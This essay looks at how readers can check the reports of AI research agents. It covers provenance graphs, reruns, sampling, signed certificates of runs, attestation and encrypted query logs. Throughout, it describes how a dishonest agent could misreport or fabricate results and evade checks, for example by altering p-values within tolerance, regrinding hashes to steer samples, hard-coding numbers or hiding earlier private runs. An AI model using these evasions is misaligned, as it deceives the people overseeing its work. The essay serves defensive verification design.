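Tracing a paper's numbers does not check the sentences that interpret them. Rasheed and colleagues argue that PROV records and agent logs show what a system ran but not why its evidence supports a particular claim. Their main example is another project by The AI Scientist, which aimed to reduce the computing resources needed to train neural networks. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computing operations and 18% more time, yet the paper claimed improved efficiency. The logs contained all the relevant numbers, but independent evaluators still spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

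They propose that research agents store a graph in which each claim has links to its evidence, marked as supporting or contradicting it. Four measures would then show how easy a report is to audit:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that have a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses.
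- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Rasheed and colleagues expect the objection that such graphs take too much work, and reply that checking by hand takes more. The objection is weak for a multiverse anyway, because eight statements for each of 144 branches make 1,152 in total, which fit in a small file.

The proposal suits a multiverse better than a literature review, the task in the worked example for these measures. Measuring contradiction transparency normally requires finding all the conflicts in a body of evidence, which is difficult. In a multiverse, the declared set already contains the conflicting results, so a reader can count them. Soundness normally depends on a language model's judgment of whether a passage supports a sentence, but a program can check "30 of 144 branches show a significant fall in accidents" by counting rows. Only a sentence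 like "street lighting makes roads safer" still needs judgment, and linking it to the 30 significant branches without the other 114 would mislead readers.

A link to the exact data can also expose a false description. Baker and colleagues re-examined a demonstration in which an AI agent predicted gene activity in mouse brain tissue. Its authors cited a reference set of 5,613 cells, but the agent had used a tutorial file containing only 1,000 of them. Predictions for the featured gene had a correlation of 0.09 with the measured values using that file, and 0.26 using the full set. In Baker and colleagues' own system, a notebook links each claim to the datasets and jobs behind it, which would have made the smaller file visible. They add that their guarantees cover the record of the analysis, not the quality of the science. A fully traced result can still be a weak correlation, such as 0.26,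 or come from a regression that omits the variable that explains it.

Under Rasheed and colleagues' standard, a research agent isn't auditable if reviewers must rerun its experiments, which seems wrong for multiverses. They require that reviewers be able to verify the agent's claims from the report, the graph and the cited sources, with far less effort than the original work took. Avoiding reruns makes sense for a laboratory study or a month of model training. But an agent can invent a graph as easily as a number, and most of the lighting study's branches would take seconds to rerun.

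## Rerunning branches to check the reported results

The checker can test a reported number directly by rerunning its branch with the committed data, code, options and seed on a machine that the agent doesn't control, then comparing the new output with the committed one. If the agent changed 0.06 to 0.04 in the results file, the rerun gives 0.06 again, even if the provenance graph behind the 0.04 is tidy. Reruns often differ slightly even when nobody has altered the results, so the checker has to decide in advance how close the two results must be.

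### Three standards of agreement

Under the strictest standard, both runs must produce identical bytes, which the checker can test by comparing two hashes. Under a looser standard, the results may differ within a stated tolerance, such as 1% of the estimate. Under the loosest standard, only the conclusion must match, meaning that the estimate has the same sign and the p-value is on the same side of 0.05.

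| Standard | Alterations it catches | Alterations it misses | Honest results it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Any change to the output | None | A file that contains its creation date; a sum that the computer added up in a different order |
| Within 1% | An estimate that the agent moved by 5% | An estimate that it moved by 0.5%, even if p drops from 0.0505 to 0.0494 | A branch whose shuffles had no fixed seed |
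| Same conclusion | A change in p from 0.06 to 0.04 | A change in p from 0.04 to 0.001; a doubled effect | A branch with p very close to 0.05 |

How many results pass depends heavily on how closely they must match the published ones. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, had 85 teams reproduce one published study of immigration and support for social policy. The 39 teams that received the original code matched the sign and significance of 95.7% of the results, but came within 1% of the published number for 76.9%. For the 46 teams that had only a description of the methods, the figures were 89.3% and 48.1%.

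Many of these mismatches were the checkers' own mistakes. Even the teams with the original code generally wrote their own version of it, and some forgot variables, included the wrong countries or pasted the wrong results into the form. Only 14 of the 85 teams matched every number to within 1%. A checker should therefore run the agent's code unchanged first. Rewriting the code from the branch's description is a separate test, useful for finding scripts that don't match their labels.

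### Why honest reruns differ

The simplest cause is a missing seed. With the lighting study's 500 shuffles and no fixed seed, two runs of a branch with a p-value around 0.06 will give p-values that differ by 0.03 or more about one time in twenty. The agent should fix a separate seed for each branch. One seed for the whole program isn't enough if branches run in parallel, because the random numbers each branch gets may depend on which branch started first.

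A rerun can also give different results because the computer adds numbers in a different order. Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits and round after every operation, so (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A program that splits a long sum among several processor cores may combine the parts in whatever order the cores finish. The results normally differ only in the last few digits, but that can be enough for a Poisson model that barely meets the convergence test in one run to fail it in another. Running the branch on a single core, or always combining the parts in the same order, removes the difference but is somewhat slower.

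Software versions can cause larger differences. In 2019, version 3.6.0 of R changed how its `sample` function draws random numbers, so the same seed gives different shuffles before and after the update. *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* describes an event where researchers tried to reproduce each other's work and could not recover some results because nobody had recorded the package versions and the packages had since changed. Compilers, which translate source code into a program a machine can run, may also order arithmetic differently from one version to the next.

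The agent can avoid most of this by supplying a *container*, a file that packages the code with its complete software environment, and committing to the container's hash. If the container includes compiled programs, the checker may also want *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program byte for byte. Otherwise the checker has to trust that the program came from that source code.

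Rounding for display also depends on the software. Breznau and colleagues found that R rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit, while Stata, another statistics program, always rounds it up, so 0.125 becomes 0.12 in R and 0.13 in Stata. Comparing unrounded results avoids this problem.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make the order of additions harder to control. They do thousands of additions at once, and the small programs that run on them, called *kernels*, split up a sum partly according to the size of the data. The split may also depend on the GPU model. When a branch trains a neural network, each rounding difference feeds into the next training step, so two runs with the same seed can produce increasingly different results.

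Developers have begun to solve this for training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on reproducible builds for AI, reports that the teams behind the open-source projects SGLang and slime achieved fully reproducible reinforcement-learning training. DeepSeek's training software for its V4 model also includes kernels that add numbers in a fixed order.

### Branches that call a language model

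A branch that uses a hosted language model to classify accident reports is the hardest to rerun. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, points out that the same prompt can produce different text even if the user fixes the random seed and every sampling setting. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels split their sums differently depending on the batch's size. The scores the model gives each possible next word therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

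*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes and orders, and counted how often the model's scores agreed to the last bit.

| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
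| vLLM, default | 60% | 24% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% | 65% |
| SGLang, default | 53% | 27% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100% | 70% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 296 comparisons. With a different set of attention kernels, the two deterministic modes reached 82% and 86% on Gemma, the second of these small open models. Conditions other than batch size also vary on a server. When Qin and colleagues changed how the server divided a long prompt into chunks, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons on Gemma. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen word unchanged, so these figures overstate how many classifications would change.

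Vosti, the researchers' own server software, fixes the choice of kernel in advance. The researchers used automated tools to prove that batching and caching do not affect its scores. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons they ran across seven models. The proof covers only consistency, so a deterministic server could still return the same wrong answer every time.

Estimates of how much determinism slows a server vary because the researchers measured different things. In CoRun's tests, matrix multiplication alone took up to 36.2 times as long with batch-invariant kernels. For SGLang as a whole, the overhead was about 34% after optimization. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server's total output fell by 56% when one request that needed determinism was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

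Newer designs try to limit that overhead to the requests that need repeatable results. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, checks it, and regenerates the parts that fail. CoRun pads batches to standard shapes so ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order each time. *BlockLock* (2026) also uses ordinary kernels and fixes the batch size, but it doesn't guarantee the same result if that size changes.

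A checker can't use any of these methods if the model's provider doesn't offer them. The recorder can instead save every response, so that the checker can rerun the rest of the branch from the saved text. This doesn't show that the model gave those responses, so the checker can also resend a random sample of the prompts and see how often the new classifications match the saved ones. If the model normally repeats its own answer 97% of the time but matches only 80% of the saved answers, the agent should explain the difference.

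Keeping the AI model out of the branches is better still. In Gao and Xiao's assessment of ten management-journal papers, AI agents wrote scripts with fixed seeds, and the scripts produced the estimates. An agent might write a different script the next time, but a checker only has to rerun the original.

### How often published code reproduces its results

Rerunning human researchers' code often fails to reproduce their reported results. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues (2024) reran the code of 168 research teams that had answered the same six questions from the same raw data. The reruns exactly reproduced only 52% of more than 1,000 answers.

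Pérignon and colleagues found higher reproducibility rates for teams that had better coding skills or put in more effort, and lower rates for complex code and for results at the extremes of the distribution. Researchers' seniority and peer-review ratings made no apparent difference. The teams were also very overconfident that their own work would reproduce.

*Reproducible Science* (Menkveld, 2023), a blog post by one of the co-authors, gives a failure rate of only 29.1% for the same experiment, close to the 30.3% at leading economics journals. The post doesn't define failure, but the figure probably counts small differences as successes.

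*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo et al., 2026) sampled 600 published papers at random from 62 journals. Data were available for only 144, and the researchers could obtain source data for another 38. Of the 143 papers they assessed, 53.6% reproduced precisely, with every statistic matching. The rate was 73.5% when approximate matches were included, with effects within 15% and p-values within 0.05 of the original.

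The accepted manuscript breaks the results down by the materials available, though its totals differ slightly from the published ones. Paper counts can be fractional because Miske and colleagues tested several claims in some papers and split the weight of each of those papers among its claims.

| Materials available | Papers | Precise match | Precise or approximate match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75% | 88% |
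| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data only | 39.7 | 11% | 38% |

For 63% of the papers with both data and code, the checkers had to do little more than run the code.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports a higher figure. Independent teams reproduced 85% of the results in 110 articles from 12 journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams fixed file paths and installed missing packages without counting either problem as a failure. The researchers call their sample highly selective and say the rate may be an optimistic upper bound.

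Older studies often found much lower rates. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021), only 25% of the published code ran without cleaning. That paper cites an earlier study in which about 4% of programming notebooks from GitHub gave the same result when rerun. These studies used different standards and different kinds of samples, so the rates don't form a trend.

When the code is badly packaged, a mismatch is weak evidence that the agent altered the branch. If 48% of honest results fail to match and altered ones always fail, a mismatch only about doubles the odds of alteration. If the agent supplies a container in which 99% of honest branches reproduce exactly, a mismatch multiplies those odds by 100. An agent can test its package in a clean environment before reporting, so it seems fair to require a complete successful run and treat any later mismatch as serious.

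### Checking a random sample

The checker should rerun all 144 branches of the lighting study. If each branch trained a neural network for a day, a checker might be able to rerun only a sample.

Suppose the agent altered *m* of *n* branches and the checker reruns *k* of them, chosen at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose *k* branches from *n*, and C(n − m, k) of those choices contain no altered branch. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every altered branch, so:

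P(catching at least one) = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

If the agent changed 14 of the 144 branches from non-significant to significant, the share of significant results would rise from 21% to 31%. The first rerun would miss the altered branches with probability 130/144, the second with probability 129/143 and the third with probability 128/142. The product is 0.73, so three reruns would detect the changes only 27% of the time. Detecting them 95% of the time would take 27 reruns.

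| Altered branches | 3 reruns | 10 reruns | 27 reruns | Reruns needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 19% | 137 |
| 5 | 10% | 31% | 65% | 64 |
| 14 | 27% | 65% | 95% | 27 |
| 22 | 39% | 82% | 99% | 17 |

The chance of catching altered results depends much more on the share of branches altered than on the size of the multiverse. If the agent altered a tenth of the branches, rerunning 29 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, even in a multiverse of a million. But no small sample can rule out one or two alterations, so the checker should always rerun the branches that the report's text emphasizes.

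A checker who knows which results the agent would want to fake can catch more cheating by rerunning more of those than a simple random sample would include. In this example, the report shows 44 significant results, of which 14 are false. Rerunning eight of the 44 at random gives a 97% chance of catching at least one false result. The checker should still sample the other branches, because the agent may have marked unwelcome results as failed, or its user may have wanted to find no effect. The checker should also rerun more of the extreme estimates, since Pérignon and colleagues found them less reproducible even when no one suspected cheating.

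The formula assumes that rerunning an altered branch always exposes the alteration. If half of the alterations are small enough to fall within the tolerance, 27 reruns catch the agent only about three quarters of the time.

### Who draws the sample, and when

The agent must commit to all its results before anyone draws the sample. If it knows that the checker will rerun branches 12, 57 and 130, it can alter only the results of other branches. If it learns the sample after finishing the analysis but before committing, it can restore the true results for those branches. The agent must not draw the sample itself, since it would choose branches whose reported results it knows are correct.

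Other readers also need to know that the checker didn't favour the agent when choosing branches. The checker can choose them by applying a rule to a random number that a public service publishes after the commitment, so that anyone can repeat the draw.

Deriving the sample from the hash of the results would avoid the wait for a public number, but it would let the agent influence which branches are rerun. The agent can't predict the hash, but it can add a space to the file, compute the new hash, see which branches it selects, and repeat until the sample contains no altered branch. With 14 altered branches and 27 reruns, about one draw in 21 contains none of them, so the agent would need about 21 attempts on average, which takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

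A similar trick is possible with public random numbers if the agent can commit to many versions of its results, so a registry should accept only one set of results per study.

### Tolerance as a loophole

Any tolerance gives the agent some room to alter results. Suppose the checker accepts a rerun if its estimate is within 15% of the reported one. The agent can take a branch with a p-value of 0.09, report a larger estimate with the same standard error so that the p-value falls just below 0.05, and still pass. If street lighting had no effect, inflating estimates this way would raise the expected number of significant branches from about 7 to about 14, or to about 20 with a 25% tolerance.

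Researchers use both of these bounds for a different purpose. Miske and colleagues used 15%, as did Gao and Xiao for the ten management papers. For 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao allowed 25%, because their agents usually had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the original databases and so couldn't be expected to match the results exactly. But a checker who has the agent's own data and code has no reason to accept such large differences.

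Gao and Xiao didn't need the 15% tolerance even for the ten papers. Most of the original code was in Stata, and their agents rewrote it in Python or R. Apart from differences due to rounding in the published tables, the largest difference they list is 0.04%. With a tolerance of 0.04%, a p-value could cross 0.05 only if it started within about 0.0001 of that threshold.

Requiring a fixed seed for random steps makes a wider tolerance unnecessary. Without a seed, a tolerance of 0.03 on the p-value would cover most of the variation between honest runs of 500 shuffles, but it would also let the agent report 0.07 as 0.045.

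If some numerical noise remains, the declaration should state a tolerance based on measurements. Before any results exist, the agent can run its code on invented data on several machines, and the checker can set the tolerance slightly above the largest difference between machines. If the reported and rerun p-values are on opposite sides of 0.05, the report should not count the branch as significant, even if the difference is within the tolerance.

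Small differences can also be evidence of misreporting if they tend to go in the same direction. Random noise should make the reported p-value too low about as often as too high. If 12 reruns differ slightly from the report, the probability that noise alone would make the reported p-value lower in all 12 is 1 in 4,096. A change of software version could also shift many branches the same way, so the checker should rule that out before accusing anyone.

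### What a perfect rerun leaves open

A script can pass every rerun without analysing anything if the agent writes 0.04 into the code or has the script read the number from a saved file. To test for this, the checker can delete all saved results, shuffle the accident numbers among the districts, and rerun the script. A real analysis will almost always give a different answer on the shuffled data, while an invented 0.04 will stay the same.

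If the script is real, a perfect match confirms that this code gives this result on this data. It doesn't detect earlier attempts, so an agent that tried other seeds or analyses and kept the ones it liked will still pass. Miske and colleagues make the same point about human researchers, whose results can reproduce precisely even if the researchers selected them from many analyses.

Reruns also require access to the data, which privacy rules or contracts may forbid. In that case, the evidence has to come from the original run.

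## Having a trusted system certify the original run

Readers cannot rerun an analysis if the data are confidential, if the data or an outside service no longer exists, or if the computation is too large for anyone else to repeat. Vilhuber (2026) reported in *TRACE*, a talk from June of that year, that 62% of the 384 papers the American Economic Association's data editor assessed in 2025 used data with access restrictions. The editor's team obtained private access for 45% of these restricted papers, so it could not access the data for about a third of all 384. Even when the data are open, nobody can rerun a branch that sent accident reports to a commercial language model once the provider has withdrawn that model.

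In such cases, the published code is not enough. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave behind the same files as one that actually reproduced a number. The operator of the machine that ran the code can distinguish the two by recording what happened and vouching for the record.

TRACE (Transparency Certified) is a set of rules and software for certifying the original run. Under TRACE, the operators of computer systems certify what ran on them, so readers don't have to rely on researchers to certify their own work.

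### How TRACE records a run

The operator first writes a *system certificate*, which lists what the system can guarantee, links to the relevant policies and contains a public key. The operator keeps the matching private *signing key*, and anyone can use the public key to check signatures made with it. Under TRACE, the system can be a computing platform, a special queue on a cluster, or a documented procedure that people carry out. TRACE's *Banco de Portugal* describes a laboratory that already works much like this, but without the signature. Outside researchers write scripts, the bank's staff run them on the bank's servers, and the researchers receive the outputs after a review.

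Li, McPhillips and colleagues (2025), in *TROV*, describe the record of a run, which takes five steps to produce:

1. The system lists the files available to the code, with the location and content hash of each. This list is an *arrangement*.
2. It runs the code under stated conditions, for example without internet access.
3. It makes a second arrangement. Files that appear only in this one are products of the run, provided that nothing else could write to the same folders.
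4. It writes a *declaration* describing the files, the arrangements and the run.
5. It signs the declaration, and an independent authority timestamps the signature.

The declaration and the files it describes form a *Transparent Research Object*, or TRO. The files can stay where they are because their hashes identify them. An operator can therefore publish a TRO for a run on confidential data, and anyone who later gets access to the data can check that the file is the one used in the run.

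TROV, the Transparent Research Object Vocabulary, is the fixed set of terms for writing declarations, so that programs can read and compare them. It also includes a way to justify claims, the *warrant chain*:

```
claim about the TRO:    includes all input data
  warranted by the run:     isolated from the internet
    warranted by the system:    can provide internet isolation
```

A program can check that each claim rests on a condition of the run, and that each condition rests on a capability in the certificate. But the operator declares those capabilities itself, so a complete chain shows that the claims are consistent but doesn't show that they are true. The same term can also cover very different safeguards. Li and colleagues mention one system that cuts off the network automatically and another that only confirms that the user has switched it off.

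The example above also has a gap, because a script without internet access can still read a weather file from another folder on the same server, and the declaration would not list that file. Li and colleagues say that isolation justifies the claim about input data only "in part", but the example in TRACE's *TRO Declaration Format* relies on isolation alone. Preventing access to the rest of the machine would help, but TRACE's *TROV Vocabulary Reference* lists that capability as still under discussion.

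### Certifying the 144 branches

Suppose the accident file in the lighting study contains medical details, so only a statistics office may hold it. The agent sends the office its script and its declared set, and the office adds the accident, traffic and weather files, so the first arrangement has 5 files. The run writes one output file per branch, including a file with the warning for each of the 12 Poisson models that don't converge, so the second arrangement has 149. The office removes the accident file before releasing the rest and records the removal in a third arrangement with 148 files, so readers can see exactly what it withheld.

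Readers should count the branches in an arrangement, which has a line for each file location, rather than in the declaration's overall list of files. TRACE identifies a file by its content alone, so if the 12 warning files are identical, the overall list includes them only once and has 138 entries.

As with an RO-Crate, the office should record the grid as separate runs so that readers can match outputs to options. It can give each branch its own run and settings file, since Li and colleagues expect most TROs to describe a sequence of smaller runs.

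The signed record supports the report's four claims to very different degrees.

| Claim | What the record supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared the branches before it had results | The declared set existed before this run | The agent may have seen results from earlier runs |
| It ran each branch once, as described | The system ran this script on these files | Earlier attempts; a script that doesn't match its labels |
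| The reported results are the results of those runs | The outputs appeared during this run and have not changed since | A script that simply prints 0.04 gets the same signature |
| It ran nothing else on the data | Nothing | Every other run, on this system or elsewhere |

The third claim gets the most support. The project software's checking command, documented in tro-utils' *Usage*, lists every output that the agent has edited since the run or deleted from the published folder. A script that prints invented numbers passes this check because, according to TRACE, the system is responsible only for a record of the code's execution. Readers can still find the invented numbers by reading the script, which the office can publish even though the data are secret.

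All of this assumes an honest operator. The tro-utils software computes the file hashes itself, but the operator supplies the start time, the end time and conditions such as "isolated from the internet". The signature protects those entries even if they are false.

Readers also need to check that the signature is the office's. TRACE's *Conceptual Model* says that a valid signature proves which system signed the declaration and that the declaration has not changed. That holds only if readers know whose key it is. One of the two signing methods in use puts the public key inside the declaration, and no third party vouches for its owner, so an agent could generate a key, call itself a statistics office and sign its own TRO. With the other method, a certificate authority confirms the signer's identity, but readers still have to check that the signer is the system named in the declaration. TRACE's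 *TRO Packages* acknowledges that the package alone cannot prove who signed it.

### Deployment in 2026

SIVACOR, the project's reference system, was live by June 2026. An author submits data and code, the system runs the code on the data, and the author receives a signed TRO to send to a journal. A journal, university or research institution can run its own copy. Vilhuber estimates that 20–40% of submissions to the American Economic Association's journals could use it, and says that partners at central banks and the World Bank are already implementing TRACE-compliant capabilities. The slides don't include the number of TROs issued or the number of journals that accept them, so they aren't evidence that the system is widely used.

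Only organizations may issue TROs. The first journal to accept one from a given organization examines that organization's procedures, and other journals can then rely on its judgment. Vilhuber compares this to the certificates that identify websites, and argues that organizations will guard their reputation because their signatures are worthless without it. That seems plausible for a central bank, but less so for a small institute certifying its own staff's work.

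TRACE's *TROV Versioning and Roadmap* describes version 0.1 of the standard as a draft and schedules the first stable version for June 2027. A tool that fully checks warrant chains should come before then. In June 2026, describing the software environment was still listed as an open issue, which is a weakness because results can depend on package versions.

### Certifying or repeating

TRACE's developers believe that certification can spare readers a rerun, and they call this the central purpose of a TRO. Vilhuber asks, "What if it were not necessary to re-run the code?" The argument goes back to 2019, when several of the same people wrote *Reproducibility by Other Means*. In that paper, McPhillips, Willis and colleagues say the natural sciences require that others could repeat a procedure in principle, that they can review the means of repeating it, and that they can do this review without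 repeating the work. Chemists don't expect to duplicate a synthesis exactly, and would consider it a problem if they had to do so just to evaluate a paper.

Others want someone to run the code again. 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK in Practice* (2025) presents CODECHECK, in which a volunteer runs the author's code to reproduce a publication's results. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that the journal or conference rebuild the software environment and run the experiments itself, recording every repair it makes. The reason for rerunning the code is that files that worked once on the author's machine may be incomplete. TRACE's developers acknowledge this in *Motivation*, which says that without repeating the computations there is no guarantee that the author's files are complete or usable. Vilhuber also lists completeness among the things a TRO cannot confirm.

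Both sides are right, because a certificate shows where a number came from and a rerun shows whether someone else can get it again. If the lighting script reads its weather file from a shared folder that nobody packaged, the certified results are real, but the published package will fail when someone else runs it. Conversely, if a branch used a language model that no longer exists, a rerun is impossible, but a certificate can still show what the model returned in the original run.

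Chemists who evaluate a paper without repeating the experiment trust its authors to have done what they describe. Readers of an AI agent's report have less reason for such trust, so they have a greater need for either a certificate of the original run or a rerun.

In SIVACOR's main use, certifying a run is nearly the same as repeating it. Authors have usually run the analysis on their own computer first, so the certified run repeats it from the submitted files on a different machine. If that machine has no access to other files, a successful run also shows that the submitted files are enough to run the analysis. A certificate for a month-long job on a university cluster is different because that job may never be run again.

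Cost is the other point of dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility in machine learning, calls an independent server that runs submitted code the ideal solution, but an unlikely one in the near future because it is expensive to host, secure and maintain. SIVACOR doesn't refute this, because the platform *Position* proposes includes proprietary software, large models and an AI auditor that inspects the code for hard-coded results, whereas many economics papers need only an ordinary computer. *Review the Code, Not the Story* suggests a reduced set of tests for expensive experiments, plus full-scale reruns of a sample.

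Sampling would also work when readers can't see the data. The statistics office could certify the original run of all 144 branches, rerun 27 of them chosen at random after the agent has published its results, and sign the comparison. Readers would then have both kinds of evidence. But if the data are public and each branch takes seconds to run, it is simpler for readers to rerun everything themselves.

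### Hardware attestation

A reader who doesn't trust the office to report honestly can ask for evidence from the processor. In *hardware attestation*, the processor signs a measurement of the code it is running with a key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to extract. Intel and AMD build this into many server processors. It works as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a region of memory that it encrypts, so the operator's own software cannot read or change it.
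2. It loads a program into that region and computes a hash of it, the *measurement*.
3. The program hashes the data, script and options, runs the branches, and hashes the outputs.
4. The processor signs a short report containing the measurement and a value supplied by the program.
5. The reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of the published program.

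The third step is necessary because the measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. A generic program that can run any R script has the same measurement whichever script it runs. The program therefore has to hash the script and data itself and put the result in the report. Intel and AMD processors leave 64 bytes for this, which is enough for the 32-byte root of a Merkle tree covering all 144 branches.

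Attestation often slows ordinary computations by only a few percent, though programs that constantly move data in and out of protected memory can slow down much more. Large cloud providers rent suitable machines, and Nvidia has offered attestation on data-center processors since its H100 generation, so it can cover model training as well as regressions.

The reader still has to trust the manufacturer and the published program, and the protection is weakest against the person who owns the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a run that never happened. Attestation therefore helps most when the hardware belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the study, and would do less to stop a statistics office that owns its servers and is determined to fake a run.

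### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need to trust either the operator or the chip. The agent publishes the results with a proof that a given program produced them from data with a given hash. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the data.

To make such a proof, software translates the program into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The prover runs the program, records all the intermediate values and commits to them in an encoded form. The encoding spreads any error, so one false step makes the equations fail at almost every place a checker might look. The checker therefore needs to test only a few random places, which the prover cannot choose because they depend on the commitment. Checking usually takes seconds or less, even if the program ran for hours.

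Statistical models have a helpful property here, because checking an estimate is often easier than finding it. In a Poisson regression, let *yᵢ* be the number of accidents in row *i*, *xᵢ* the variables in that row and *b* the estimates. The best-fitting *b* satisfies

Σ *xᵢ* (*yᵢ* − exp(*xᵢ* · *b*)) = 0

The software may need ten rounds of guessing to find *b*, but a proof only has to show that the final *b* satisfies the equation within rounding error.

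The prover does most of the extra computation. Producing a general-purpose proof commonly takes thousands of times as much computation as running the program, and sometimes far more. Each branch of the lighting study needs one fit to the real data and 500 to shuffled data, which makes 72,144 fits for 144 branches. At five milliseconds per fit, the whole multiverse takes six minutes. If proving takes 10,000 times as long, the proof takes about six weeks on the same machine. More machines or a proof tailored to the model can shorten this, but somebody usually has to rewrite the R or Python script for the proof software, and the rewritten version may round numbers differently.

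Cryptographers have demonstrated proofs of training for logistic regression and for neural networks much smaller than current commercial models. For now, such a proof makes sense for a few headline branches run on secret data whose owner nobody trusts. For most multiverses, the owner's signature or attestation is much more practical.

### An accurate certificate for the third of three runs

Suppose the statistics office runs the agent's whole grid three times, each with a new seed, and finds 26, 27 and 30 significant branches. The person filing the report asks for a signature on the third run and submits only that one. The office is honest and its record of the third run is correct, so the signature, timestamp, hashes and warrant chain all pass verification.

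TRACE's rules allow researchers to choose which runs get signed. *TRO Packages* gives the example of a system that runs dozens of computations a week, where researchers choose which results to publish and the operator signs only those. The operator then doesn't have to sign exploratory runs. Vilhuber presents the chance to fix minor bugs before submission as one of SIVACOR's benefits, so discarded runs are a normal part of using it. Readers can't detect these runs from the timestamp, because it shows when the office signed, not when or how often the code ran.

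The current vocabulary has no standard way to disclose the other two runs. The TROV draft defines only two conditions for a run, and both concern the internet. TRACE suggests that readers ask about a TRO's inputs, code, outputs, software environment and run conditions, but not about how many runs came before it. Attestation and cryptographic proofs have the same limitation, since each of the three runs could have a valid attestation or proof.

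Committing to the seeds before the first run would remove most of the benefit of choosing among runs, except where a branch's results vary despite a fixed seed or the agent changed the code between runs.

For those cases the office could number every run and sign the statement "run 3 of 3", together with the hashes of the declarations for the first two. This would be easy to add, because an operator that signs on request already has to keep the original declaration of any run it may later sign. TROV also lets operators define their own terms, so the office could introduce a condition such as "lists all earlier runs" without waiting for the next version.

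The count should include every run that read the office's accident file, whatever project name the researcher gave. Otherwise the researcher could open a new project for each attempt and receive three certificates marked "run 1 of 1". But a researcher who has a copy of the file on a laptop can do the first two runs there, and the office will then correctly certify the third as the only one it ran.

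## Detecting analyses run outside the record

Suppose two agents submit identical reports on the lighting study. Both declared 36 branches, which were the Poisson models for 6, 12 and 24 months. Both found a significant fall in accidents in 20 of them, or 56%. Each package contains a timestamped declaration, matching hashes, a log with one attempt per branch, and code that reproduces every number.

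Agent A chose its branches before it had any results. It used Poisson regression because accidents are counts, and it left out the three-month comparison because it expected too few accidents. Agent B, like the agent in the earlier timestamp example, ran all 144 branches privately before declaring these 36. It then deleted its private files, gave the same two reasons as agent A, and made a clean record.

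Nobody can tell from the packages which agent is which. The argument has four premises:

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Agent B can analyse the data before its record begins. | Someone else controls the data, or withholds the outcomes until the agent has declared its branches. |
| The private run leaves no trace anywhere else. | Someone outside the project measures how much computing the agent used. |
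| An honest agent could have submitted the same package. | Nothing, but statistics can show that honest agents rarely would. |
| A check that reads only the package gives identical packages the same verdict. | Nothing. |

Better hashes, logs or certificates don't help detect analyses run outside the record, because agent B's second run happened exactly as logged. A reader needs evidence from outside the package.

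### Sending every query through one gate

If the data exist in only one place, and that place logs every query, the log is complete. The statistics office that counts every run on its accident file is a simple example, but readers have to trust the office.

Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues (2019), in *STAR*, designed a gate that no single party controls. It works in four steps:

1. The data owner encrypts the dataset, publishes it with a description of the variables, and splits the decryption key among several servers. Universities in different countries could run these.
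2. A researcher computes a statistical test on the encrypted data. *Homomorphic encryption* makes this possible, because it allows additions and a few multiplications on encrypted numbers. The result is still encrypted.
3. The researcher sends the result to the servers, which together carry out the final division and decrypt the answer. No server can do this alone.
4. As they decrypt it, the servers add an entry to a public log. The entry is a certificate with the test's position in the sequence, the kind of test and the result.

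Researchers therefore can't read a result without publishing it. If agent B had to work this way, its 36 certificates would be numbered 145 to 180, and a reader would ask about the first 144.

An auditor can use the full sequence of tests to correct for how many were run. STAR does this with *α-investing*, which gives the researchers a budget for false positives and bases each test's significance threshold on what remains. A significant result adds to the budget and a non-significant one reduces it. In one example, the budget starts at 0.05, a significant result adds 0.0125, and a non-significant one removes three quarters of what is left. Three tests with p-values of 0.0012, 0.2331 and 0.0049 then have thresholds of about 0.036, 0.045 and 0.012, so the first and third count as discoveries.

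The correction is reliable only if the log includes every test. If the last p-value had been 0.03, it would have missed its threshold of 0.012. But if the researcher had hidden the failed test before it, the threshold would have been 0.045, and 0.03 would have passed.

α-investing suits a series of separate hypotheses better than a multiverse. With these settings, five non-significant branches in a row would cut the budget from 0.05 to about 0.00005, although all five are versions of the same test. For a multiverse, the numbered log is the useful part.

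STAR is a research prototype that supports four tests (the t-test, Pearson's correlation, the chi-squared test and the F-test). Each test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The researchers simulated the joint decryption with a single key because their encryption library didn't support splitting it. Poisson regression would be much harder, because it needs exponentials and repeated rounds of fitting. Even at nine minutes per fit, the 72,144 fits in the lighting study would take more than a year if they ran one after another.

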